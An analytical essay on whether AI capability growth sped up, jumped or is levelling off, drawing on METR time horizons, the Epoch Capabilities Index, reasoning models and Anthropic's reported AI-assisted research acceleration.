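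Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may have started before reasoning models appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strength in programming led some commentators to suspect that Anthropic had already trained it this way. That would explain why horizons rose before September and why non-reasoning models improved faster on the ECI, but it is speculation about one company's training. An older form of reinforcement learning, which uses people's ratings to make models more helpful, is a poor explanation for these changes because OpenAI was already using it in 2022, well before the slow year.

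More computation at answer time fits the arrival of o1 better. Reasoning models write far more before they answer, and a longer chain of thought gives them more chances to notice and correct mistakes. But this doesn't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet or why other non-reasoning models began to improve faster.

Another suggestion is that developers put more software engineering into their training data. This would raise METR's horizons directly, and it fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile. But it would not by itself explain why Epoch AI's mathematics index also accelerated.

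Reinforcement learning probably explains more of the faster trend than any other cause, with answer-time computation adding to it from September 2024. The forecaster who dated the change in trend to April leaned towards chain of thought as the cause, though he noted that the fit was imperfect because several models without it were on the faster trend. He also fitted separate lines to models with and without it, including models that had not set records, and thought the result was good evidence for this explanation. He added that companies may have scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time, in which case comparing the two lines could not separate the causes.

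The cause affects whether the faster slope should last. The commentary *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, argues that companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computation, but not once it used a large part. On that view, the speed-up is temporary. If horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, then returned to the old rate, they would end up about ten times as long as under the old trend. This would be a step, but it would happen so gradually that it would look like a change in slope for those two years.

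A reader of that commentary thought METR's 80% horizons already showed this pattern, with stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The ECI doesn't support the return to the earlier slope, because its best score rose by about 13 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, more than twice the rate of the non-reasoning line.

### Horizons without written reasoning

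One way to see how much written reasoning contributes is to test models without it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

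They then estimated horizons using METR's method. Some of the human times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of benchmarks, questions and attempts.

When models answered without written reasoning, their time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a horizon of only about three minutes. The growth rate changed little when the researchers left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times. Within individual subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

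At that rate, the horizon without written reasoning grew about eightfold (three doublings) between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. METR's ordinary horizon grew about two-hundredfold (nearly eight doublings) between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in slightly less time. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. Their explanation agrees with OpenAI's perplexity figures.

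The comparison is rough because most of the 43 benchmarks consist of questions, while METR's agents write and run programs. An agent that works for hours has many chances to see the results of its actions, and removing the chain of thought from a short answer doesn't show how much those chances help. Ward and colleagues also point out that answering at once may be unnatural for a reasoning model, which would make its horizon look too short and widen the gap. The confidence interval includes METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, but not the much faster rates METR has found since 2023.

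A model that writes no reasoning also differs from a non-reasoning model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet weren't trained as reasoning models, but both could work through a problem in writing when a prompt or an agent's software led them to. The results therefore show that written reasoning matters a great deal, whichever kind of model produces it. They can't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from writing more, because stopping a model from writing removes both.

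### Was it a new architecture?

The explanations for the speed-up concern training methods, training data and computation at answer time, not a new design for the neural network. The best example of a new architecture in the strict sense is the move from recurrent networks to transformers after 2017. A recurrent network reads a text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can relate every piece of a passage directly to the others.

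Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation that change saved. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the standard recurrent design) of up to about 29 million parameters and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same error in predicting text. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer. At a lower error, which takes more computation to reach, it needed 29 times as much. At the amounts of computation used in 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold.

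The transformer's advantage grows because its error falls faster as computation increases. After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, suppose the error is proportional to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is computation and q is larger than p. The saving from using the new design is then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p were two-thirds of q, for example, the new design's saving would grow as the cube root of computation, so a thousandfold increase in computation would make the saving ten times as large.

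Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amount of computation used in 2023 and found that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient to train as an LSTM. They estimate that all the improvements they considered made training about 3,360 times as efficient. On a log scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain, and a better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more training text accounts for most of the rest. Most of the smaller changes each made training less than twice as efficient, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their individual gains.

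From this, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is more "punctuated" than a smooth exponential, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This is the best support in the literature for the idea that a new architecture can be a major event, but it doesn't show that capability jumped when the transformer appeared. In the same results, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was modest at first and grew as developers used more computation. Computation for notable models was growing by about 4.1 times a year, so the advantage also grew exponentially. A single invention would then appear on a chart mainly as a steeper slope.

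Reasoning models may have followed a similar course, with a small step at first and larger gains as companies put more computation into reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this, though they mention that reinforcement learning might also help more at larger scales. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though it made answers more expensive. With computation growing 4.1 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, compared with about three years for the transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017.

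The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments that used roughly a millionth of the computation it refers to, and a small error in either exponent would change it greatly. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. The study measured errors in predicting text, and reducing those errors need not lengthen time horizons.

METR's data can't show whether time horizons jumped when transformers replaced recurrent networks, because its oldest model, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Companies rarely publish the full designs of their leading models, and smaller changes to the transformer may have contributed to the gains of 2024. But nobody has yet measured a jump in time horizons that resulted from a new architecture in the strict sense.

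## How can a further jump be told from a faster trend?

A jump and a faster trend look the same on the day a surprising model comes out. It is still unclear how much of the speed-up that came with reasoning models was a jump, even with two years of later releases to judge by. The possible jumps from 2026 have only a few months of later releases.

An equation shows what later releases can add. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, or a score on an index such as the ECI, and let τ be the date of the suspected change. For models released after τ,

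y = a + bt + s + d(t − τ) + error

Here a + bt is the old trend, s is the size of the step and d is the change in slope. After a pure step, later models stay the same distance above the old trend, whereas after a slope change the distance keeps growing. If the surprising model was a fluke, later ones fall back to the old trend. Both s and d can be positive, as Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

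The first model after the change isn't enough to separate s from d. If it comes out T years after τ and is J above the old line, a step of J fits it exactly, and so does a slope change of J/T. When T is short, the slope change is absurdly large, since one extra doubling after a month becomes twelve extra doublings a year.

With n models released at even intervals over T years, the standard error of the new slope is

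(σ/T) × √(12(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)))

where σ is the standard error of one measurement. For a confidence interval that spans a factor of two in each direction, σ is about half a doubling. Suppose growth has sped up from three doublings a year to six. Five models released over three months would give the new rate with a standard error of about 2.5 doublings a year, almost as large as the change itself. Over a full year the error would fall to 0.6, and the change would be obvious.

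The jump also has to be larger than the uncertainty in the comparison. METR gives models the same tasks, so some errors cancel out when two models are compared, and the difference between them can be real even if their intervals overlap. But people single out models that did surprisingly well, and a model can do that by luck. If twenty models are all exactly on trend, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will land above its 95% range.

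A jump is also easier to tell from a faster trend if it has a cause with a known date. If a change in how developers build models caused the jump, models with that change should be above the old trend line and models without it should not. The evidence on reasoning models only partly fits this pattern, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already above the line and was not a reasoning model.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

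Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this score did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But at METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon should have grown about 1.4-fold in those two months anyway. The score was therefore only about 1.4 times what the trend predicted, a small difference given its confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours.

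That interval also overlaps with the one for the previous Claude model, Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from the October version of METR's data file, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April, is even less informative. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours to between 16 and 17 hours by that date. METR's finding of "at least 16 hours" therefore fits the existing trend, but METR would have reported the same finding if the true figure were 100 hours.

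The case for a jump at Mythos comes mostly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos about 161. The earlier trend was nearly 16 points a year, which would have added fewer than three points in two months, but the score rose by about eight.

Anthropic also calculated how much the slope had changed, and the result depended heavily on where it put the break. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure covers only two months, and any one-off jump in so short a period will look like a large change of slope.

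One reader of these figures argued that Mythos was a one-time jump caused by its size. In his view, a company gains once when it starts training a larger class of model, and progress then continues at the old rate. He pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7, a later model in the smaller class, was back on the old trend line. But he also noted that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 partly on the output of Mythos. In that case, Mythos helped keep the old trend going, and the Opus models might otherwise have fallen below it. If size caused the jump, it came from more computation in training and is not evidence about new architectures.

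Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, read Mythos as close to trend on the ECI. Later scores support his reading. If Mythos was a step for the whole field, the models that followed should have stayed clearly above the old trend. But GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in early September, when Epoch AI's line for reasoning models would have been at about 165 if it had continued from its June value of 162. Epoch AI fitted the line partly to recent models, so those models were bound to be fairly close to it.

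In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered revenue as well as benchmarks. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. But the company had been winning customers from OpenAI, and it could gain market share without faster progress in AI as a whole. Todd proposed watching for another three to six months to see whether Anthropic could keep up its longer-term rate of ten times a year once it had most of the market.

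### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

GPT-6 Astra may have made a large jump on a different measure, the time horizon of a model answering without a chain of thought. Ward and colleagues estimated that horizon at about three minutes for GPT-5.5. An estimate for Astra, which OpenAI released less than half a year after GPT-5.5, runs from roughly 8 minutes to an hour. Ward and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 373 days. At that rate, going from three minutes to eight would take 17 months, and reaching an hour would take more than four years.

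The range is so wide because the estimate depends on assumed failures on longer tasks. The analyst has to assume these failures if Astra passes most of the questions in a test, because the test then shows only that its horizon is long, not how long.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-minute questions and nobody has tested it on anything longer. METR's formula then gives a 50% horizon of

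h = 2 minutes × 4^(1/β)

where β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 the horizon is 8 minutes, and with β = 0.4 it is 64 minutes. Adding more assumed failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. The two ends of such a range can differ by a factor of eight even though the model's actual answers are the same.

Even 8 minutes would be well above the trend, so the estimate is worth taking seriously. But it is a single data point, and no results from later models have confirmed it. It also doesn't show what caused the increase. A new network design could let a model do more work before it produces its first word, but so could a larger network of the same design or training that rewards quick answers. Unless OpenAI discloses that it changed the architecture, there is no good reason to favor a new design over the other two explanations.

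### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, rose faster in 2026 than scores on almost any other benchmark. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

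If we treat the scores as success rates, their odds grew at a fairly even pace, even though the scores look like a series of jumps. The odds tripled each month from March to July and grew about 2.7-fold a month from July to September. Three points can't establish a trend, but these fit a single steep S-curve about as well as they fit a special jump at Astra.

On the same day, the foundation also ran Astra in a second scaffold, or harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context as it works. Astra's score rose to 99.9%, so the change of software added 37 percentage points. In odds, this gain was larger than all the progress since March, although near 100% a small difference in score makes a large difference in odds. If the score had been 99%, the gain in odds would have been a tenth as large.

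A line from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September therefore combines two changes. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. The higher score still matters for what people can do with Astra, because they can use the better software too. This is the only 2026 case in which somebody kept the model fixed and changed one other thing, so the cause of the jump is much clearer here than in the others.

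### Anthropic's unreleased models

Settling the debate about Mythos required data on several later models from the same company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied it, drawing on benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

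METR included these models when it estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It later gave 1.7 in the document that accompanied Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because METR added data from newer, unreleased models.

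A rough calculation shows why those models matter. Mythos was about 5.4 points above the old trend and came out halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. Suppose this was a single jump, with the underlying rate unchanged at 15.5 points a year, and Anthropic's models were spread evenly over the year. A straight line fitted to that year would then be 6 to 8 points a year too steep, depending on whether it had to join the old line. Progress would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

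One step at Mythos could therefore produce much of the apparent change in slope, but the result falls short of 1.9 and only just reaches the bottom of METR's interval. It reaches 1.9 only if later models keep moving further from the old line. They would do so after a slope change, but a second step in the summer would also fit. In the component-curve view, the slope change might be two or three steps close together, and a few months of data can't rule that out.

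METR's figure is also less precise than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

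Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier, so Anthropic's slope could double while the best score in the world kept rising at its usual pace. This would reconcile METR's result with the ECI, on which GPT-6 Astra was close to trend. But the ECI doesn't include Anthropic's best models, which are unreleased, so the frontier may have moved further than the index shows.

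METR's staff thought a doubling of the rate was likely but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that they disagreed. They do not seem to have set out to find an acceleration, since thezvi says the team had not expected a substantial one.

### Did AI-assisted research cause it?

METR roughly estimates AI's contribution at 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

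This makes it difficult to attribute a break at a particular date to AI assistance. The measured break is in October 2025. By METR's account, much of the change at that time came from something else, and AI's contribution grew afterwards. A cause that strengthens month by month should steepen the trend gradually, so a straight line with a single break would be only an approximation, and its slope would understate the latest rate of progress. METR lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further as one reason its estimate could be too low.

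The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano favour a rival explanation, that progress sped up because inputs rose. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computation, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably. METR doesn't think training computation was responsible, which leaves the number of researchers, the computation used for experiments, and spending on data as possible causes. It also lists non-AI factors among the reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration.

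The two explanations overlap because AI agents are an input, and Anthropic has to buy the computation they run on. If the company doubles the number of agents working on its research, one economist could call that automation and another could call it more labour. They would disagree about how long the speed-up lasts. A speed-up from rising spending ends when the spending stops rising, but better models could keep improving the research that produces their successors, at least until something else limits it.

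Direct evidence of how much AI helps is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gives these answers little weight because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions by itself.

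Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used this figure to estimate how much coding agents help researchers. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models he tried imply that the agents at least doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they also have to wait for experiments to run.

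### The redactions and the replies

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details about possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

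According to thezvi, METR was allowed to publish only part of its case, and the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

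Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reply. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

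Anthropic had already described its progress in a risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

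The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but the figure of 2 mattered to how Anthropic presented its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

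Another year of models would do more than further detail about the past year to show whether Mythos was a single step or part of a faster trend. If Mythos was a step and nothing else changed, the AECI should go back to rising by about 15 points a year. If the trend is now 1.9 times as fast, it would rise by about 29. The two forecasts would be 14 points apart by October 2027, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. The AECI would only show this difference if its benchmarks are still hard enough, and METR says they are increasingly saturated.

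## Have time horizons begun to level off?

While Anthropic's critics and METR argue over how much progress has sped up, other researchers think the trend is about to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, whose theorem about multiplied S-curves came up earlier, make the best-developed case for this in a February 2026 paper. They argue that METR's own data support a plateau about as well as they support an exponential.

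In late 2025, it was reasonable to think that time horizons had begun to level off. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released that November, had one of about 160 minutes. Those figures imply a doubling time of more than nine months, compared with the long-run seven. On a linear scale, horizons had risen in roughly a straight line since o1-preview, as the middle of a logistic curve does.

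Ge and colleagues think gains from pretraining dried up because making models larger became too expensive. Training in reasoning then brought rapid gains, as new techniques usually do at first, but they expect these gains to fade too. The perplexity figures that OpenAI released nine months later support their account of pretraining.

### Two fits that put the turning point close to the present

Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They first fitted a single logistic curve:

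h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve to earlier data and reported an inflection point far in the future.

The second fit used the model with separate logistic curves for the base and reasoning terms. The base curve's inflection point fell on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. The reasoning curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2026, then still four months away. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

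Ge and colleagues say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own and that they judged every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. The evidence supports their disclaimer about forecasting better than it supports the bolder title of the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. That version's abstract repeats the disclaimer and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

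### What the errors measure

The paper compares the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons in minutes. The last column below is the square root of that error, which gives the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Squared error in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
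| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Likelihood of the task results | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | Likelihood of the task results | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic seems to fit much better than the other curves in the table, but it is the only one that was fitted to minimise the quantity in the third column. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

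If γ₂ is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so it can fit at least as well when both are fitted to the same standard. Its error in the bottom row is eight times as large because the two fits were optimised for different measures. This difference in error therefore can't be evidence against exponential growth.

Squared error in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 30% miss on a 160-minute horizon is 48 minutes, which adds 2,304 to the total squared error. A 30% miss on a 4-minute horizon adds 1.4, so the newest model counts 1,600 times as much as one from the time of GPT-4. A logistic curve that fits the recent models closely puts GPT-4's horizon at around 20 seconds, but METR measured 5.4 minutes. That sixteenfold miss adds about as much to the total as a 3% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

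METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so they are about the same size for all models on a logarithmic scale. If the curves are fitted in minutes instead, the choice between them depends mostly on the random error in the last three or four models. The argument for fitting in minutes is that it gives recent models more weight, and the question is whether growth is slowing now.

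### How the forecasts have fared

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. The single logistic has its inflection on 6 June 2025, between o3's 94 minutes in April and GPT-5's 138 minutes in August. The curve must have been at roughly 100 to 115 minutes on that date, so its ceiling is between 200 and 230 minutes, or less than four hours.

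METR had already measured a longer horizon than that. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses that model's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as its example. The figure comes from the old suite, so it needs no conversion. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, when the curve stood at about 160 minutes. The curve is therefore 130 minutes too low for this model, which adds 16,900 to the total squared error, about 40 times the combined squared error of the 15 fitted models.

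Claude Opus 4.5's result could be a fluke, and its interval on the new suite extends down to 2 hours 50 minutes. Comparing later models with the ceiling requires adjusting for the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Even the 55% adjustment raises the ceiling only to between five and six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at twice that in February, though the bottom of its interval and the lowest of METR's adjusted estimates are both close to five hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours in April.

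The two-curve model has held up only slightly better. An exponential fitted to the same 15 models gives a horizon of just under five hours on the old suite in July 2026, so the two-curve forecast must have been close to that too. At that point the two-curve model's reasoning term was about half complete and its base term nearly finished. The remaining growth in both terms could roughly double the horizon to ten or eleven hours, equivalent to 11 to 17 hours on the January suite. Models reached that range between February and April, before the two forecasts were due to separate. METR's long-run exponential was also too low.

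The newest figures are even further from a plateau at that level. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information's report on METR's November update, which found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is a second-hand account of results from a different task suite, so the exact ratio to the earlier ceilings means little, but the error would have to be very large for either ceiling to be correct.

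### Why a ceiling is so hard to estimate in advance

The failure of these two ceilings doesn't rule out others. The early part of a logistic curve is close to K·e^(r(t − t₀)), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. Early data can determine r and the product K·e^(−rt₀), but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling K doubles the early curve, and moving t₀ one doubling time later brings the curve back to where it was. A forecaster can therefore choose almost any ceiling and find an inflection date that fits the early data.

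The curves separate slowly even after that. If E is what the exponential would have reached by a given date, the logistic curve has reached

h = E/(1 + E/K)

The table uses a doubling time of seven months and compares ceilings of 4, 8 and 16 hours with no ceiling. All the curves share the same early growth.

| Months | No ceiling | 16-hour ceiling | 8-hour ceiling | 4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
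| 0 | 1 h | 0.9 h | 0.9 h | 0.8 h |
| 7 | 2 h | 1.8 h | 1.6 h | 1.3 h |
| 14 | 4 h | 3.2 h | 2.7 h | 2.0 h |
| 21 | 8 h | 5.3 h | 4.0 h | 2.7 h |
| 28 | 16 h | 8.0 h | 5.3 h | 3.2 h |
| 35 | 32 h | 10.7 h | 6.4 h | 3.6 h |

At month 14, the curve with a 4-hour ceiling reaches its inflection point at 2 hours, while the curve with an 8-hour ceiling is at 2.7 hours. The gap is about 0.4 of a doubling, less than the typical error in one METR measurement. By month 28, it is still only 0.7 of a doubling. An analyst would need results from several AI models released well after the inflection point to tell the two ceilings apart, and by then the slowdown would be obvious without curve fitting.

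The fifteen-model fit shows how unstable an estimate of the ceiling is. Adding only Claude Opus 4.5 to the data would raise the ceiling by a large amount. The Bayesian reanalysis found that a saturating curve still described METR's January data about as well as an exponential. A plateau at 200 hours, for example, is compatible with everything METR has measured so far. But the later models show that the earlier data had not located a plateau.

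### A test that runs out of hard tasks

An apparent plateau on METR's chart could be an artifact of the test, because the January suite has very few tasks that the best models still fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, and Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks.

Under METR's formula, a large increase in the time horizon could leave average scores on such a suite nearly flat. With β = 0.7, a model with a 20-hour horizon should complete 54% of tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a model with an 80-hour horizon should complete 76%. If the suite has ten such tasks, this fourfold increase in the horizon adds about two successes. A few broken tasks that no model can pass would also hold down the estimated horizon, as faulty problems held down scores on FrontierMath.

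If capability itself were levelling off, successive models would keep failing at about the same task length, even when the tasks were sound and the test included longer ones. METR's results from early 2026 showed no such pattern. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

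The November update is a better test because Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which should have revealed any plateau the old suite missed. Growth remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and so depends less on any one suite, doesn't show a slowdown either. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI calculated its own figure, but that figure would have been hard to reach if its models had hit a plateau.

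The update shows that models perform poorly on tasks that need judgment, but it does not yet show a trend. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. A skill can be weak but improving quickly, so only results from several generations of models could show that it has stalled.

### How long are the tasks that AI completes in real research?

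The most serious evidence for slower growth comes from AI companies' internal data. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports success rates for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

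A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that METR's chart misleads people about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons he gets by converting ECI scores into METR's units. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. His claim about growth is based only on OpenAI's data, because Google's chart, as he describes it, covers a single period.

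Differences in workers' experience can explain much of the 33-fold gap in level. METR's task lengths are the times of people new to the work, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff when METR compared them. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, correcting for this difference would shrink the gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten. His comparison also uses extrapolated horizons of six to nine hours, while the longest 80% horizon he quotes from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

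METR's tasks also differ from real work. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. METR lists these differences itself, and Witkin repeats them in *Against the METR graph*. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. These differences are a good reason to expect much shorter horizons in an office, but Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

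A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, since it equals about five doublings at one every four months. Whether the gap is growing therefore matters more than its size. Naam's claim that it is growing depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's two published bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

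| Horizon on OpenAI's internal work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These values are rough, especially in the second row, where the formula extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. But by these estimates, Naam and METR could both be right. At 50% success, the horizon on real work grew at a rate within the usual range for METR's chart, but at 80% it hardly grew, because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

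Some of that difference may have little to do with the models. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. An overall success rate of 80% then requires 94% on the remaining requests. With β = 0.7, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about seven. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such failures and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, the 80% horizon depends heavily on this failure rate, which nobody has measured well.

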